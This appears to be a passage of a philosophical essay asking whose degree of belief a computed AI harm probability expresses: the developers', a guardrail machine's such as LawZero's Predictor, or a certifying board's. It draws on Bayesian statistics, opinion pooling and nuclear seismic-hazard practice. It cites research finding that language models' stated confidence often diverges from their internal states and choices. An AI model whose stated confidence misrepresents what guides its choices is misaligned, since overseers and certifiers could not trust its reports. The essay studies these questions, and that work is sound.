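Williamson and Goldstein think experts can state an expectation for a quantity they understand directly, such as an ocean temperature. The chance of serious harm from a new kind of system is less familiar, and squared penalties are a poor way to measure beliefs about it. If the penalty is £1 million times (X − c)², someone who believes the chance is 3 in a million but states 12 in a million raises their expected penalty by less than a hundredth of a penny. The same mistake would make them overpay for the harm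 ticket by £9. The formula can also give negative weights, as it did for the ocean, and it could produce a harm probability below zero.

A learned world model would add computing demands. The method isn't feasible if a single analysis uses up the analyst's resources, and training one large model may do that. Newer techniques reduce this problem. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) describes neural networks trained to take the choice of prior and likelihood as an input, so a user can change the prior and get a new approximate posterior almost instantly. One experiment covered 162,000 approximate posteriors. The software *BayesFlow 2* (2026) offers the same kind of analysis. LawZero also trains its Predictor to approximate a posterior, so it could perhaps add such an input.

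The simulations would be harder to scale up. The ocean study needed thousands of made-up data sets, and for a system trained on human writing, each one would be a whole library of invented text. The developers would also have to list reasonable alternatives to theories that a learning program had proposed, some of which they might not understand. A smaller version seems more practical. They would keep the trained model fixed and vary only a few assumptions about how its outputs could lead to harm.

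Even this would cover only a few important numbers. A guardrail that checks every answer calculates harm probabilities that no developer ever sees. The developers might believe that its numbers are usually about right, but that is a belief about the guardrail, and they could hold it without an opinion about any particular answer.

### The model scientist

In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, a defence of Bayesian methods, French (2026) also separates the analysis from the analyst's beliefs. French, who calls himself a subjectivist and has applied these methods for more than fifty years, says the probabilities in an analysis describe the beliefs of an imaginary "model scientist" who lives in a simplified world. The real scientists consider what the model scientist should infer from the data and then decide what to infer themselves.

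The model scientist's prior may reflect the lead scientist's knowledge, the published literature, a preference for simple theories or an attempt to represent ignorance, and the statistician may adjust its form to make the computing easier. French concludes that the prior may not match any investigator's knowledge, and may be "an amalgam of several real and imaginary perspectives".

French adds that teams do not often base the prior on their own views, and that doing so risks letting their hope for an impressive result outweigh the evidence. Developers who want to release a system have a similar reason to hope for a low probability of harm. A certifier might therefore prefer a prior from another source, but the more a prior limits the influence of the developers' hopes, the weaker the case for calling the result their belief.

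On this view the developers form their belief after the calculation, if they form one at all. They check how the 3.0 in a million changes under other priors and ask what the model leaves out. They might then decide that they wouldn't sell the harm ticket for less than £20. Williamson and Goldstein offer a formula for part of this step. French relies on discussion, and argues that nobody can fully model the judgement that an analysis is good enough, because someone would have to judge whether that model was good enough too.

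### A divided team and an undecided developer

So far "the developers" could have been one person, but a model may combine the judgements of several people, as French noted in *Whose Judgement?* (2024). Suppose that one engineer gives the high theory a prior of 0.1 percent and another gives it 5 percent, while both keep the original ratio between the other two theories. After the tests, the first engineer's probability of harm is 1.2 in a million and the second's is 11.4 in a million, so they disagree about whether the system meets the limit of 10 in a million. The official figure of 3.0 in a million is neither engineer's belief. A formula could merge their numbers, but O'Hagan points out that the result is not the belief of any individual.

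Now suppose a single developer can't decide which prior between 0.1 and 5 percent to give the high theory. The results again range from 1.2 to 11.4 in a million, but nobody believes the number at either end.

The two situations need different remedies. The engineers can compare their reasons, and the one who said 5 percent may know of a failure that the other has never heard of. The undecided developer has no one to exchange reasons with and needs more evidence or more thought. Posterior belief assessment suits this developer better than the team because its theorem concerns one person's later belief. The two engineers would each have to run it separately, starting from their own expectation. A certifier who receives only the figure of 3.0 in a million can't tell which of these situations, if either, produced it.

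## Does the belief belong to the machine?

If the developers never formed an opinion about the 3.0 in a million, the belief might instead belong to the machine, which computed the number and stores it. A machine used as a guardrail also acts on the number. Savage was willing to count even nations as persons, so his view doesn't immediately rule out a machine. But a thermostat also carries a number that responds to its surroundings and controls what it does, and few people would say that it believes the room is cold. Whether the machine differs from a thermostat in this respect depends on what a belief is.

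### Three accounts of belief

On a functional account, a state is a degree of belief if it changes with the evidence and combines with the system's goals to produce choices. A brain and a computer could both have such a state, because it doesn't matter what the system is made of. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that someone can accept this account of belief and still deny that computers are conscious. A stricter version uses the scientific study of human minds to determine what a belief must do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that a machine whose internal workings differ greatly from a human's might not have beliefs by that standard.

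Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs only by what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a formula by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

On other views, a system must understand a claim, or be conscious, to believe it. Sceptics argue that a language model doesn't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses the goal of a process with the means of achieving it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth about some things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. This answer doesn't address consciousness.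 *AI Wellbeing* expresses doubt that belief requires consciousness, but if it does, no behavioural experiment can show that a machine believes anything.

### A calculator and a guardrail

A calculator that runs Bayes' theorem doesn't have a degree of belief on any of these accounts. Suppose someone enters the developers' prior and the test results, and it returns 3.0 in a million. If they then enter the certifier's prior instead, it returns 12.1 in a million. The output responds to evidence, but it responds just as readily to a change of prior, and it doesn't lead to any choice. Anyone who treated the first answer as the calculator's belief would wrongly expect it to give the same answer a minute later.

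A guardrail that updates its own estimate and blocks actions comes closer to having a belief, at least on the functional account. But its behaviour reveals very little about that estimate, because with a limit of 10 in a million it does the same thing whether the estimate is 3 or 9. Ramsey measured beliefs by varying what was at stake, and engineers could do something similar by varying the limit. If the estimate were 3.0 in a million, the guardrail would start blocking the action once the limit dropped below that. In this narrow sense, 3.0 in a million would be its degree of belief.

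Under the cautious rule, the guardrail's refusal doesn't reveal its degree of belief. It blocks the system because 1,000 in a million exceeds its limit of 10, but a belief of 3.0 in a million and a limit of 2 would explain the same refusal. The 1,000 also fails the Dutch book test. Applied to the claim that no serious harm will occur, the cautious rule selects the low theory and returns 0.9999999. At these prices, someone who bought one ticket paying £1 million if serious harm occurs and another paying £1 million if it doesn't would spend £1,000,999.90 for a certain £1 million. Bengio and colleagues designed the rule as a bound on harm, so this is no objection to it, but the number guiding the guardrail's action isn't a consistent degree of belief. The 3.0 implied by its posterior is a better candidate, though a cautious guardrail never needs to compute it.

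### Measuring a language model's confidence

A language model can state a probability in words, make bets and explain itself. LawZero's Predictor also estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language, so research on language models is relevant to it.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who say a model is 75 percent confident usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want honest models, and honesty requires an inner state that the report can match. Keeling and Street find it plausible that such states exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the three usual ways of measuring them:

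- Researchers can ask the model how confident it is. The model produces text by drawing words at random from a distribution, so any single report is partly luck.
- They can ask the same question many times and count the answers. The counts depend on a setting called temperature. If a model answers "yes" 75 percent of the time and "no" 25 percent at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes the split to 90 and 10. Using the temperature from training would remove this distortion, but it wouldn't explain why the counts should match the model's confidence.
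- They can read off the probability that the model gives to the word "yes". That probability belongs to a word rather than a claim, and there is no obvious way to combine 70 percent for "yes" with 12 percent for "probably".

Herrmann and Levinstein add that bets and penalties, the classic tools for measuring belief, don't work on a model that can't collect money. They would instead use a probe, a small separate program that tries to read from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. They propose four standards for calling what the probe finds a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, which for degrees of belief means obeying the laws of probability and staying the same when the question is reworded. It should be uniform across subjects. And the model should use it, so that editing the internal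 state changes the output as a change of belief would.

No single standard is enough to show that a probe has found a belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so the probes had apparently found something other than belief.

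The accuracy standard is hard to apply to a harm probability. Testers need questions with settled answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that this rules out claims about future events. A probe could meet the standard on questions about capital cities and still give little reason to trust its estimate of the chance that a new system will cause an accident.

### Do the measures agree?

Different measures of a small model's confidence mostly don't agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models on facts and mathematics. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the other measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Repeated sampling and internal probes agreed moderately with each other, as expected, because the researchers had trained the probes to predict whether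 the sampled answers would differ.

They also offered the models a kind of bet, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. Answering is worthwhile for anyone more than two-thirds confident. Yet the models passed on 26.8 percent of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 percent or more. By de Finetti's definition, the stated number often wasn't their degree of belief. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 30 openly available models. The correlation between stated confidence and the probability the models assigned to the words of their answers averaged 0.135 across individual questions.

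More capable models do much better. Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from each model on each of 500 cases in three settings: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some outputs were probabilities, and others were bets or decisions with stated penalties for each kind of error. They used some of the outputs to infer a single number for each case, then used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability captured over 90 percent of that predictive power. This is good evidence of belief on the interpretationist account, though Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of this and still deny that the models believe anything.

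Coherence is also improving, at least on some tests. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven leading models for the probability of a claim directly and then in pieces. The pieces should add up according to the law of total probability:

P(claim) = sum over explanations of P(explanation) × P(claim | explanation).

The two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models did worse, and some of their inconsistencies persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee from models' forecasts of stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details could increase tenfold.

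None of this covers probabilities as small as a harm probability. The true probabilities in Potash's questions were between 10 and 90 percent. If an error of 1.5 percentage points stayed the same size at smaller probabilities, it would be 15,000 in a million, far more than a limit of 10 in a million. If GPT-6.1 Sol's error instead stayed constant in log-odds, it would turn 3.0 in a million into only about 3.3. Potash's results can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because the analysis treated every answer below 1 percent as 1 percent.

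Even when a model states a probability consistently, its internal activity may encode a better-calibrated one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forecasts were right only 70 percent of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93. Probabilities that a probe read from the model's internal activity had an average calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. On the functional account, the model's belief would be whichever number guides its choices, and good calibration doesn't by itself show that the probe's number guides them.

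Counting answers can mislead too. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were told to choose each of two actions with a given probability. After reasoning, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 always picked the more likely action when the probabilities were unequal. Someone who inferred the models' confidence from the counts would have concluded that they were certain.

It is also unclear which machine holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So copies of one model can hold different degrees of belief on the same evidence, and a guardrail that reasons before it estimates might block an action on one run and permit it on the next.

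### The exact posterior and the machine's estimate

Computing the exact posterior, P, would take far too long with a realistic set of theories, so the system keeps an estimate, q. In the simplest version that Bengio and colleagues describe, q is a single theory, ideally the most probable one. In the three-theory example, this would be the low theory, and the harm probability would be 0.1 in a million instead of 3.0.

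Much smaller errors in q can matter as well:

| | Low theory | Middle theory | High theory | Harm probability, per million | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior P | 90.7% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 3.0 | Passes |
| q slightly too high on the high theory | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 11.0 | Fails |
| q without the high theory | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 1.0 | Passes |

In the second row, q reverses the verdict even though each theory's probability is off by at most 0.8 percentage points. By most standards, q is an excellent approximation.

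If the machine has a degree of belief here, it is surely q, because the machine stores q and acts on it, while P is stored nowhere and causes nothing. P is better understood as a standard for judging the machine's beliefs. A system with this prior and these data is arguably committed to P, as someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem. LawZero's training objective supports this reading, because only the exact posterior minimises that objective. But people don't believe every theorem that follows from their axioms, so being committed to P doesn't mean believing it.

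We also can't be certain that q amounts to one set of beliefs. A neural network that answers each question separately might give one probability of harm when asked directly and another when someone adds up its answers across theories. Potash reports that the designers of Scientist AI expect direct answers to be "potentially incoherent" and average over explanations partly for that reason.

The bounds in the 2024 paper concern P, which isn't a probability that the machine believes. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the approximate probability that the machine could believe.

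### When a language model drafts the prior

A machine may supply the prior as well. In *LLM-BI* (2025), a person describes their beliefs in words and a language model turns them into probability distributions. The opinion is still the person's, although the distributions could change when the researchers repeated the request. It is less clear whose opinion the prior expresses when the model is given only a description of the problem.

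Zou and Liu (2026) studied priors of the second kind in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate how strongly each feature in a data set affects an outcome, such as how a house's characteristics affect its price, and to give a margin of uncertainty for each estimate. They used these estimates and margins as priors in statistical models fitted to as few as 20 data points, then compared the predictions with those from the best standard prior.

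On 18 outside problems, priors drafted by the smaller Gemini model clearly helped on six, with gains of 1.7 to 7.4 percent, and clearly hurt on four, with losses of 8.8 to 57 percent. The priors also reduced the error by 5.8 percent on New York house sales from May and June 2026, which the model couldn't have memorised. When the feature names were removed, Claude returned the same nearly empty prior every time, so the information in its priors came from what the names meant.

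The models also made much the same mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, rewordings and the two companies' models, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A developer who asks several models about the high theory and gets 0.1 percent from each may therefore have something closer to one opinion than several. Zou and Liu studied ordinary statistical effects rather than rare hazards and didn't compare leading models, so the overlap could be smaller or larger in those cases.

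The models' margins of uncertainty are also a weak guide to how firmly they hold these opinions. Depending on the problem, the intervals that should have contained 95 percent of the true effects contained from 10 to 100 percent. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, the priors that implied more confidence were often worse than the vaguer ones.

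To find out whether a developer shares a drafted prior, a certifier could ask why the high theory has a prior of 1 percent. A developer who can defend the figure, and would change it on learning of a new kind of failure, holds that opinion. If the developer can only reply that it came from the model, the opinion is the model's contribution. Whether the model also believes it depends on whether the same figure would show up in the model's bets and decisions, which Zou and Liu didn't test. They warn that drafted priors carry associations from the model's training text, so the 1 percent might partly reflect the views of many writers who had never heard of this system.

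## Can a certifying institution hold a degree of belief?

In the three-theory example, the certifier arrives at a harm probability of 12.1 in a million, as if it were one person with one prior. A real certifier is more likely to be an agency or a board whose members disagree. Suppose three members study the test results and put the chance of serious harm at 2, 6 and 28.3 in a million. Their average is 12.1, which none of them believes. The system would pass if they voted, because two of the three think it meets the limit of 10 in a million, but it would fail if they averaged their estimates.

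People talk about what a regulator or a court believes, but philosophers disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true and what would make it true.

### Accounts of group belief

On the simplest account, a group's belief is just a summary of its members' beliefs, so a group believes a claim if all or most of its members do. For degrees of belief, the summary has to be some kind of average, and the certifier would believe 12.1 in a million much as the average family has 1.9 children. But any collection of people has an average, even strangers on a bus who have never discussed the matter. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert also pointed out that two committees can have the same members but hold different views.

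Gilbert holds that a group believes a claim when its members have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body. They must then speak and act, as far as they can, as a single believer of that claim would. They don't have to believe it privately, but a member who contradicts it without saying "personally, I think" gives the others grounds for complaint. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the transcript of a meeting of its expert advisers, contains an example of such a rule. The chair, Gregory Halnon, announced that the committee speaks only through its published letter reports, and that anything a member said in the meeting was that member's individual opinion. The three certifiers could jointly commit themselves to 12.1 in a million in the same way.

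Christian List and Philip Pettit go further and argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They start from a problem with majority voting. Suppose all three certifiers agree that a system may run only if its world model is sound and the model puts the risk under the limit, and they vote as follows:

| | Is the world model sound? | Does it put the risk under the limit? | May the system run? |
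|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's answers are consistent. A certifier that has to give reasons for its decisions, and stick to them in later cases, must therefore overrule the majority on at least one question. If it votes only on the first two questions and derives the last answer from them, it will certify a system that two of its three members would have refused.

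List and Pettit conclude that a group which keeps its views consistent in this way, and acts on them, has views that don't reduce to its members' views on the same question. This fits the functional account of belief. By that standard, an agency could have a degree of belief if it revised its harm probability after each round of tests and based its inspections and permits on the number, but not if it only copied the number onto a form and filed it.

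K. Brad Wray thinks that groups accept claims but don't believe them. Wray borrowed the distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that a claim is true, and nobody can produce that feeling at will. Acceptance means using a claim as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it, and people can decide to do that. A defence lawyer, for example, can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Wray argued that groups decide on their views in light of their goals, so their views are acceptances. Defenders of group belief reply that a group trying to find out the truth can't adopt just any view it likes, and that a group's beliefs needn't resemble a person's in every respect.

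A believer has only one degree of belief in a claim at any one time, while someone who merely accepts a number can use different numbers for different purposes. The certifier might use 12.1 in a million to be cautious when deciding on a permit, and its middle member's 6 in a million when deciding how many inspectors to hire. Regulators do something similar when they deliberately build pessimistic assumptions into a safety calculation. Wray's account therefore seems to fit most certification better than the others, although an agency could use one number for every purpose.

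### Turning several numbers into one

Opinion pooling is any rule for combining several people's probabilities into one. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines the two most common rules. The linear pool is a weighted average:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ.

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

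P ∝ P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × … × Pₙ^wₙ.

The symbol ∝ means that one then rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal weights, the linear pool of the three members' probabilities is 12.1 in a million and the geometric pool is 7.0 in a million. The certifier would therefore refuse the system under the linear rule and permit it under the geometric rule.

The result of a linear pool depends on whether members average their probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two members give a claim probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and then learn of evidence that is nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If each updates first, they reach 0.5 and 0.988, and the average is 0.744. If they average first, they get 0.5, and updating on the same evidence raises it to 0.9. A certifier that required a probability of 0.8 could get either verdict by choosing when to take the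 average.

This happens because Bayes' theorem, applied to an average, shifts weight towards the member who gave the evidence a higher probability. The second member thought the evidence about 4.6 times as probable as the first member did. The weights therefore move from 50 percent each to 18 percent for the first member and 82 percent for the second, and the updated average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or about 0.9. When the members update first and average afterwards, the weights stay equal.

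The geometric pool gives 0.9 in either order. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that the geometric pool has it whenever the weights add to 1. In the three-theory example, the order hardly matters even for the linear pool, because the developers and the certifier gave the test results nearly the same probability, 0.496 and 0.480. Pooling the two sides with equal weights gives about 7.5 in a million in either order.

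Some theorists reject the requirement that the order of pooling and updating make no difference. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that this requirement is unattractive when people start from different priors, and proposes a weaker one that the linear pool can meet. A certifier that gave its members equal weights out of fairness might agree, since it wouldn't want one round of evidence to give one member most of the influence.

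The geometric pool has a different fault, which is that the result depends on what people pool. If the developers and the certifier pool their probabilities for the three theories and then calculate the harm probability, they get 5.9 in a million. If they pool their two harm probabilities directly, they get 6.0. The linear pool gives the same answer both ways. The gap is tiny here, but O'Hagan and coauthors, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts, pointed out that no formula avoids both faults. (Strictly, copying one expert and ignoring the rest does avoid them, but that is hardly pooling.)

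Dennis Lindley, and separately Christian Genest and James Zidek, argued that these faults shouldn't worry anyone, because a pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief and there is no reason to expect it to behave like one. If they are right, pooling is defensible, but the certifier's 12.1 in a million isn't a degree of belief. An institution that wanted to be a single believer, as List and Pettit think it can be, would need a more demanding method, such as pooling its members' priors once and then updating the result as one person would, even when the members' own opinions drifted away from it.

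The right rule also depends on where the opinions came from. If two members both start at 0.5, and each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence that favours the claim nine to one, both will arrive at 0.9. Any average of their opinions is also 0.9, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 0.988. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List with showing that information shared by everyone favours the geometric pool, while information that people hold privately favours multiplying their opinions. A certifier that receives only the final numbers can't tell whether the information behind them was shared or private.

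It may also fail to detect that one of its experts is unreliable. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors whether former president Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, the man should also ignore that professor's answer about where Nixon lives. A linear pool with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for New Jersey and California whether or not anyone looks at the professors' other answers.

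### Keeping the disagreement on record

The certifier could give a range instead of a single number by using a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. If the set contains the developers' posterior and the certifier's, the harm probability ranges from 3.0 to 12.1 in a million. The certifier doesn't have to decide when to average, because it updates each distribution separately.

The range keeps information that pooling loses. A pooled result of 7.5 in a million could come from two parties who both believe 7.5, while the range shows that these two differ by a factor of four. It also shows how further testing brings their estimates closer, since a second round like the first would narrow the range to between 1.4 and 3.8 in a million, entirely under the limit.

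After one round, however, the range includes values above and below the limit, so the certifier needs a further rule to decide. A credal set also does not reflect how many people hold each belief. One person who puts the risk at 1,000 in a million would extend the range to 1,000, even if a hundred colleagues disagreed.

Here the credal set records what two parties think, though it could also represent one undecided person. The certifier can believe that the parties' numbers are 3.0 and 12.1, but that is a belief about their opinions, not about the chance of an accident.

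### Who owns an earthquake hazard estimate?

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a very similar problem for decades. Large earthquakes are too rare for analysts to determine from records how hard the ground might shake at a given power plant, so they have to rely on experts who disagree. In the late 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, each estimated the hazard for the eastern United States. Their mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, though their medians were much closer.

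The government and the industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that studies of this kind disagreed mainly because of procedural rather than technical differences. Earlier studies had spread responsibility over so many experts, analysts and interested parties that nobody was clearly accountable for the result. Some experts complained that their opinions were combined in a "black box".

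Equal weights had also caused trouble, because one very high estimate can dominate an average. Budnitz and colleagues warned that this can produce an answer that no one, not even the expert with the extreme view, thinks representative of the field. One expert in a past study had been certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale occur throughout the north-western United States. For such an expert on a panel of five, the committee suggested a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if only one specialist in a hundred would agree. Reducing the weight may not change the verdict. If four panellists put the chance of serious harm at 3 in a million and the fifth puts it at 1,000 in a million, equal weights give an average of 202 in a million. A weight of 1/100 on the fifth panellist still gives 13 in a million, which is over the limit of 10.

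The committee insisted that someone must own the inputs and the results, and ruled out studies by an analyst who merely collects other people's opinions. It also distinguished several things that a panel might agree on:

- the same model, or the same value for a quantity;
- the same probability distribution;
- a distribution that represents the panel as a group;
- a distribution that represents the wider scientific community.

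The committee aimed for agreement on the last of these, since agreement on the science itself is almost impossible to reach. Each expert was to give a personal interpretation first and then estimate how opinion in the whole community would be distributed. So an expert could endorse the final distribution, and share responsibility for it, while holding a different opinion.

Budnitz and colleagues wanted the interpretations that "the larger informed technical community" would have if it conducted the study itself. This community was partly imaginary, because "informed" meant that its members would have seen the same data and had the same discussions as the panel, which in reality they hadn't. Kammerer and Ake (2012), in *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*, added advice drawn from fifteen years of experience. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated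 Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and the distribution's outer limits.

The wording probably changed because the older aim was hard to apply. A reviewer can read a team's defence of a model and judge it, but can't check what a community would have thought after a study it never did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still wants the team to consider every relevant model that the community has proposed, but the team must then drop any it finds not credible, rather than keep them at a token weight for the sake of inclusiveness. In the three-theory example, if a team dropped the high theory as indefensible, the certifier's harm probability would fall from 12.1 to 1.7 in a million.

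The 2018 guidelines also define how each participant relates to the result:

| Role | Task | Relation to the hazard estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and bases a licence application on it | Owns the products, but must keep out of the technical work |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular model at a workshop | Answers for that presentation, but has no ownership of the final model |
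| Integration team | Evaluates the available models, then builds and weights the final one | Takes "full intellectual ownership", as a team and as individuals |
| Hazard analyst | Runs the calculations | Puts the team's model into practice |
| Peer review panel | Follows the study throughout and writes a closing letter | Judges whether the team has justified the model, not whether the panel agrees with it |
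| Regulator | May observe the workshops, and later reviews the study | Doesn't have to accept the result |

A machine that computes a probability of harm from theories and priors that people chose has the hazard analyst's role in this scheme. Developers who pay for the calculation, choose the priors and want permission to release the system would be both sponsor and integration team, which are separate roles in a SSHAC study.

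Intellectual ownership requires more than signing a form. Team members must be able to explain why each model has its weight, defend the result against challenges from the review panel, and judge their own published models as critically as anyone else's. Someone who can do all this probably believes something close to the result. But a member who would have chosen slightly different weights when working alone can still own the team's model in this sense, so ownership is closer to Gilbert's joint commitment than to a private degree of belief.

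The commission stresses that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right distribution. If such a test existed, the study would be unnecessary. Confidence has to come from the team having followed the process and from the review panel's endorsement. A panel can still endorse a careful study that later turns out to be wrong. The commission accepts that an earthquake larger than anyone expected, or the discovery of an unknown fault, could force people to reopen even the most thorough study.

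A certifier of AI systems could easily copy one precaution from the guidelines. Experts who know which answer would suit the sponsor may drift towards it, for example when the sponsor has already chosen a plant design that can withstand only a certain amount of shaking. The commission therefore suggests showing the team its early results only relative to a base case, without absolute values. The developers in the three-theory example know the limit, and whether they pass depends on the prior they give the high theory. A certifier could require them to fix and defend their priors before anyone calculates the harm probability.

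SSHAC studies are now common. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the commission asked every operating nuclear plant in the United States to reassess its hazards. The earthquake studies that followed used the second-highest of the four SSHAC levels, with formal workshops and a review panel.

### Agreeing on a method instead of a number

Experts and interested parties can also commit in advance to a method for producing a probability distribution, without having to adopt the result as their personal degree of belief. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, call this rational consensus and prefer it to two other goals that a study of expert opinion may have. One is a census, which surveys the distribution of views in a field, and they cite the SSHAC guidelines of 1997 as an example. The other is political consensus, which gives weight to experts according to the interests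 they represent, usually by putting equal numbers from each side on a panel.

Once the result is known, a party that dislikes it can withdraw only by showing that the method broke some requirement of good science. Suppose the developers and the certifier agree beforehand to use the equally weighted average of their two harm probabilities. The average is 7.5 in a million, so the certifier must let the system run even though it still believes that the risk is 12.1 in a million, which is over the limit.

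Cooke and Goossens set four conditions for such a method. Outsiders must be able to check and reproduce everything, the rules must encourage experts to state their true opinions, nobody may prejudge the experts, and the method must test the experts' judgements against facts. The tests use what they call seed variables, quantities in the experts' own field whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn.

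An expert gives three values for each quantity, with a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance that the truth lies below them. Over 20 quantities, about one true value should fall below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle bands and one above the highest. If four fall below and four above, the expert has been overconfident. The expert's calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly, which here is about 0.006. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how precise the expert's answers were, and uses the product as the expert's weight in a linear pool. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels of this kind, with 521 experts and about 67,000 judgements.

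Suitable seed variables may be hard to find for harm from a new AI system. Experts could predict how often the system will break a given rule in next month's tests, and the certifier could score their predictions. But skill at predicting frequent, minor failures might not carry over to a disaster with a chance of a few in a million. Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field, so the choice of questions matters. Where no relevant questions exist, they think analysts should settle for a census or a political consensus.

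Like Lindley, they deny that a group of rational people is itself a rational individual. They use "decision maker" simply as a name for the distribution their method produces, which is a weighted combination of the experts' answers.

### What a certificate reveals

A certifier could issue the same certificate, that the system meets the limit of 10 in a million, while holding different beliefs about the probability of harm. It may have done what a SSHAC review panel does, and checked that the developers properly justified their 3.0 in a million. It can then sign in good conscience even if its own degree of belief is 12.1 in a million, just as an examiner can pass a thesis without accepting its conclusion. It may instead have committed itself to a pooling method and accepted the resulting 7.5 in a million. Or it may have done its own analysis and believe the result. None of these cases settles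 what the certifier owes if an accident follows.

A refusal is no easier to interpret. The certifier may think the risk is too high, or it may have no opinion about the risk and find only that the developers haven't justified their prior.

How a certifier uses a harm probability outside the certificate is better evidence of its degree of belief than the certificate itself. On the functional account, the number is a good candidate for the institution's degree of belief if the certifier also uses it to plan inspections and advise the emergency services, and changes it when new tests come in. If the number appears only on the certificate, the certifier has accepted it just for certification.

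A certifier could be clearer by stating which of these things it had done and publishing its members' individual numbers, as some courts publish dissenting opinions. Readers would then know that the three members gave probabilities of 2, 6 and 28.3 in a million, and could ask the third member what the other two had missed.

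## Is it what an ideally rational agent would believe?

The developers, the machine and the certifier can all use a harm probability of 3.0 in a million without believing it. Perhaps the number is the degree of belief that an ideally rational agent would have given the machine's evidence. That can be true even if no such agent exists, just as "a perfect chess player would resign here" can be true although nobody plays perfect chess.

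Philosophers often use an imaginary reasoner because real people's beliefs break the laws of probability. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2020) (not the statistician who worked with Goldstein) finds the phrase "degree of belief" unclear. On the account he considers most prominent, an ideally rational agent's degrees of belief are supposed to obey those laws.

### Three versions of the ideal

In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined a robot that reasons by rules its designers choose, so that he could ask how one ought to reason without explaining how human brains work. In the opening chapter, *Plausible Reasoning*, he required the robot to represent plausibility by numbers, agree broadly with common sense and be consistent. A consistent robot reaches the same answer by every valid route, uses all the relevant evidence it has and assigns the same plausibilities whenever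 its state of knowledge is the same. Jaynes argued that the laws of probability are the only rules for handling plausibilities that meet these requirements.

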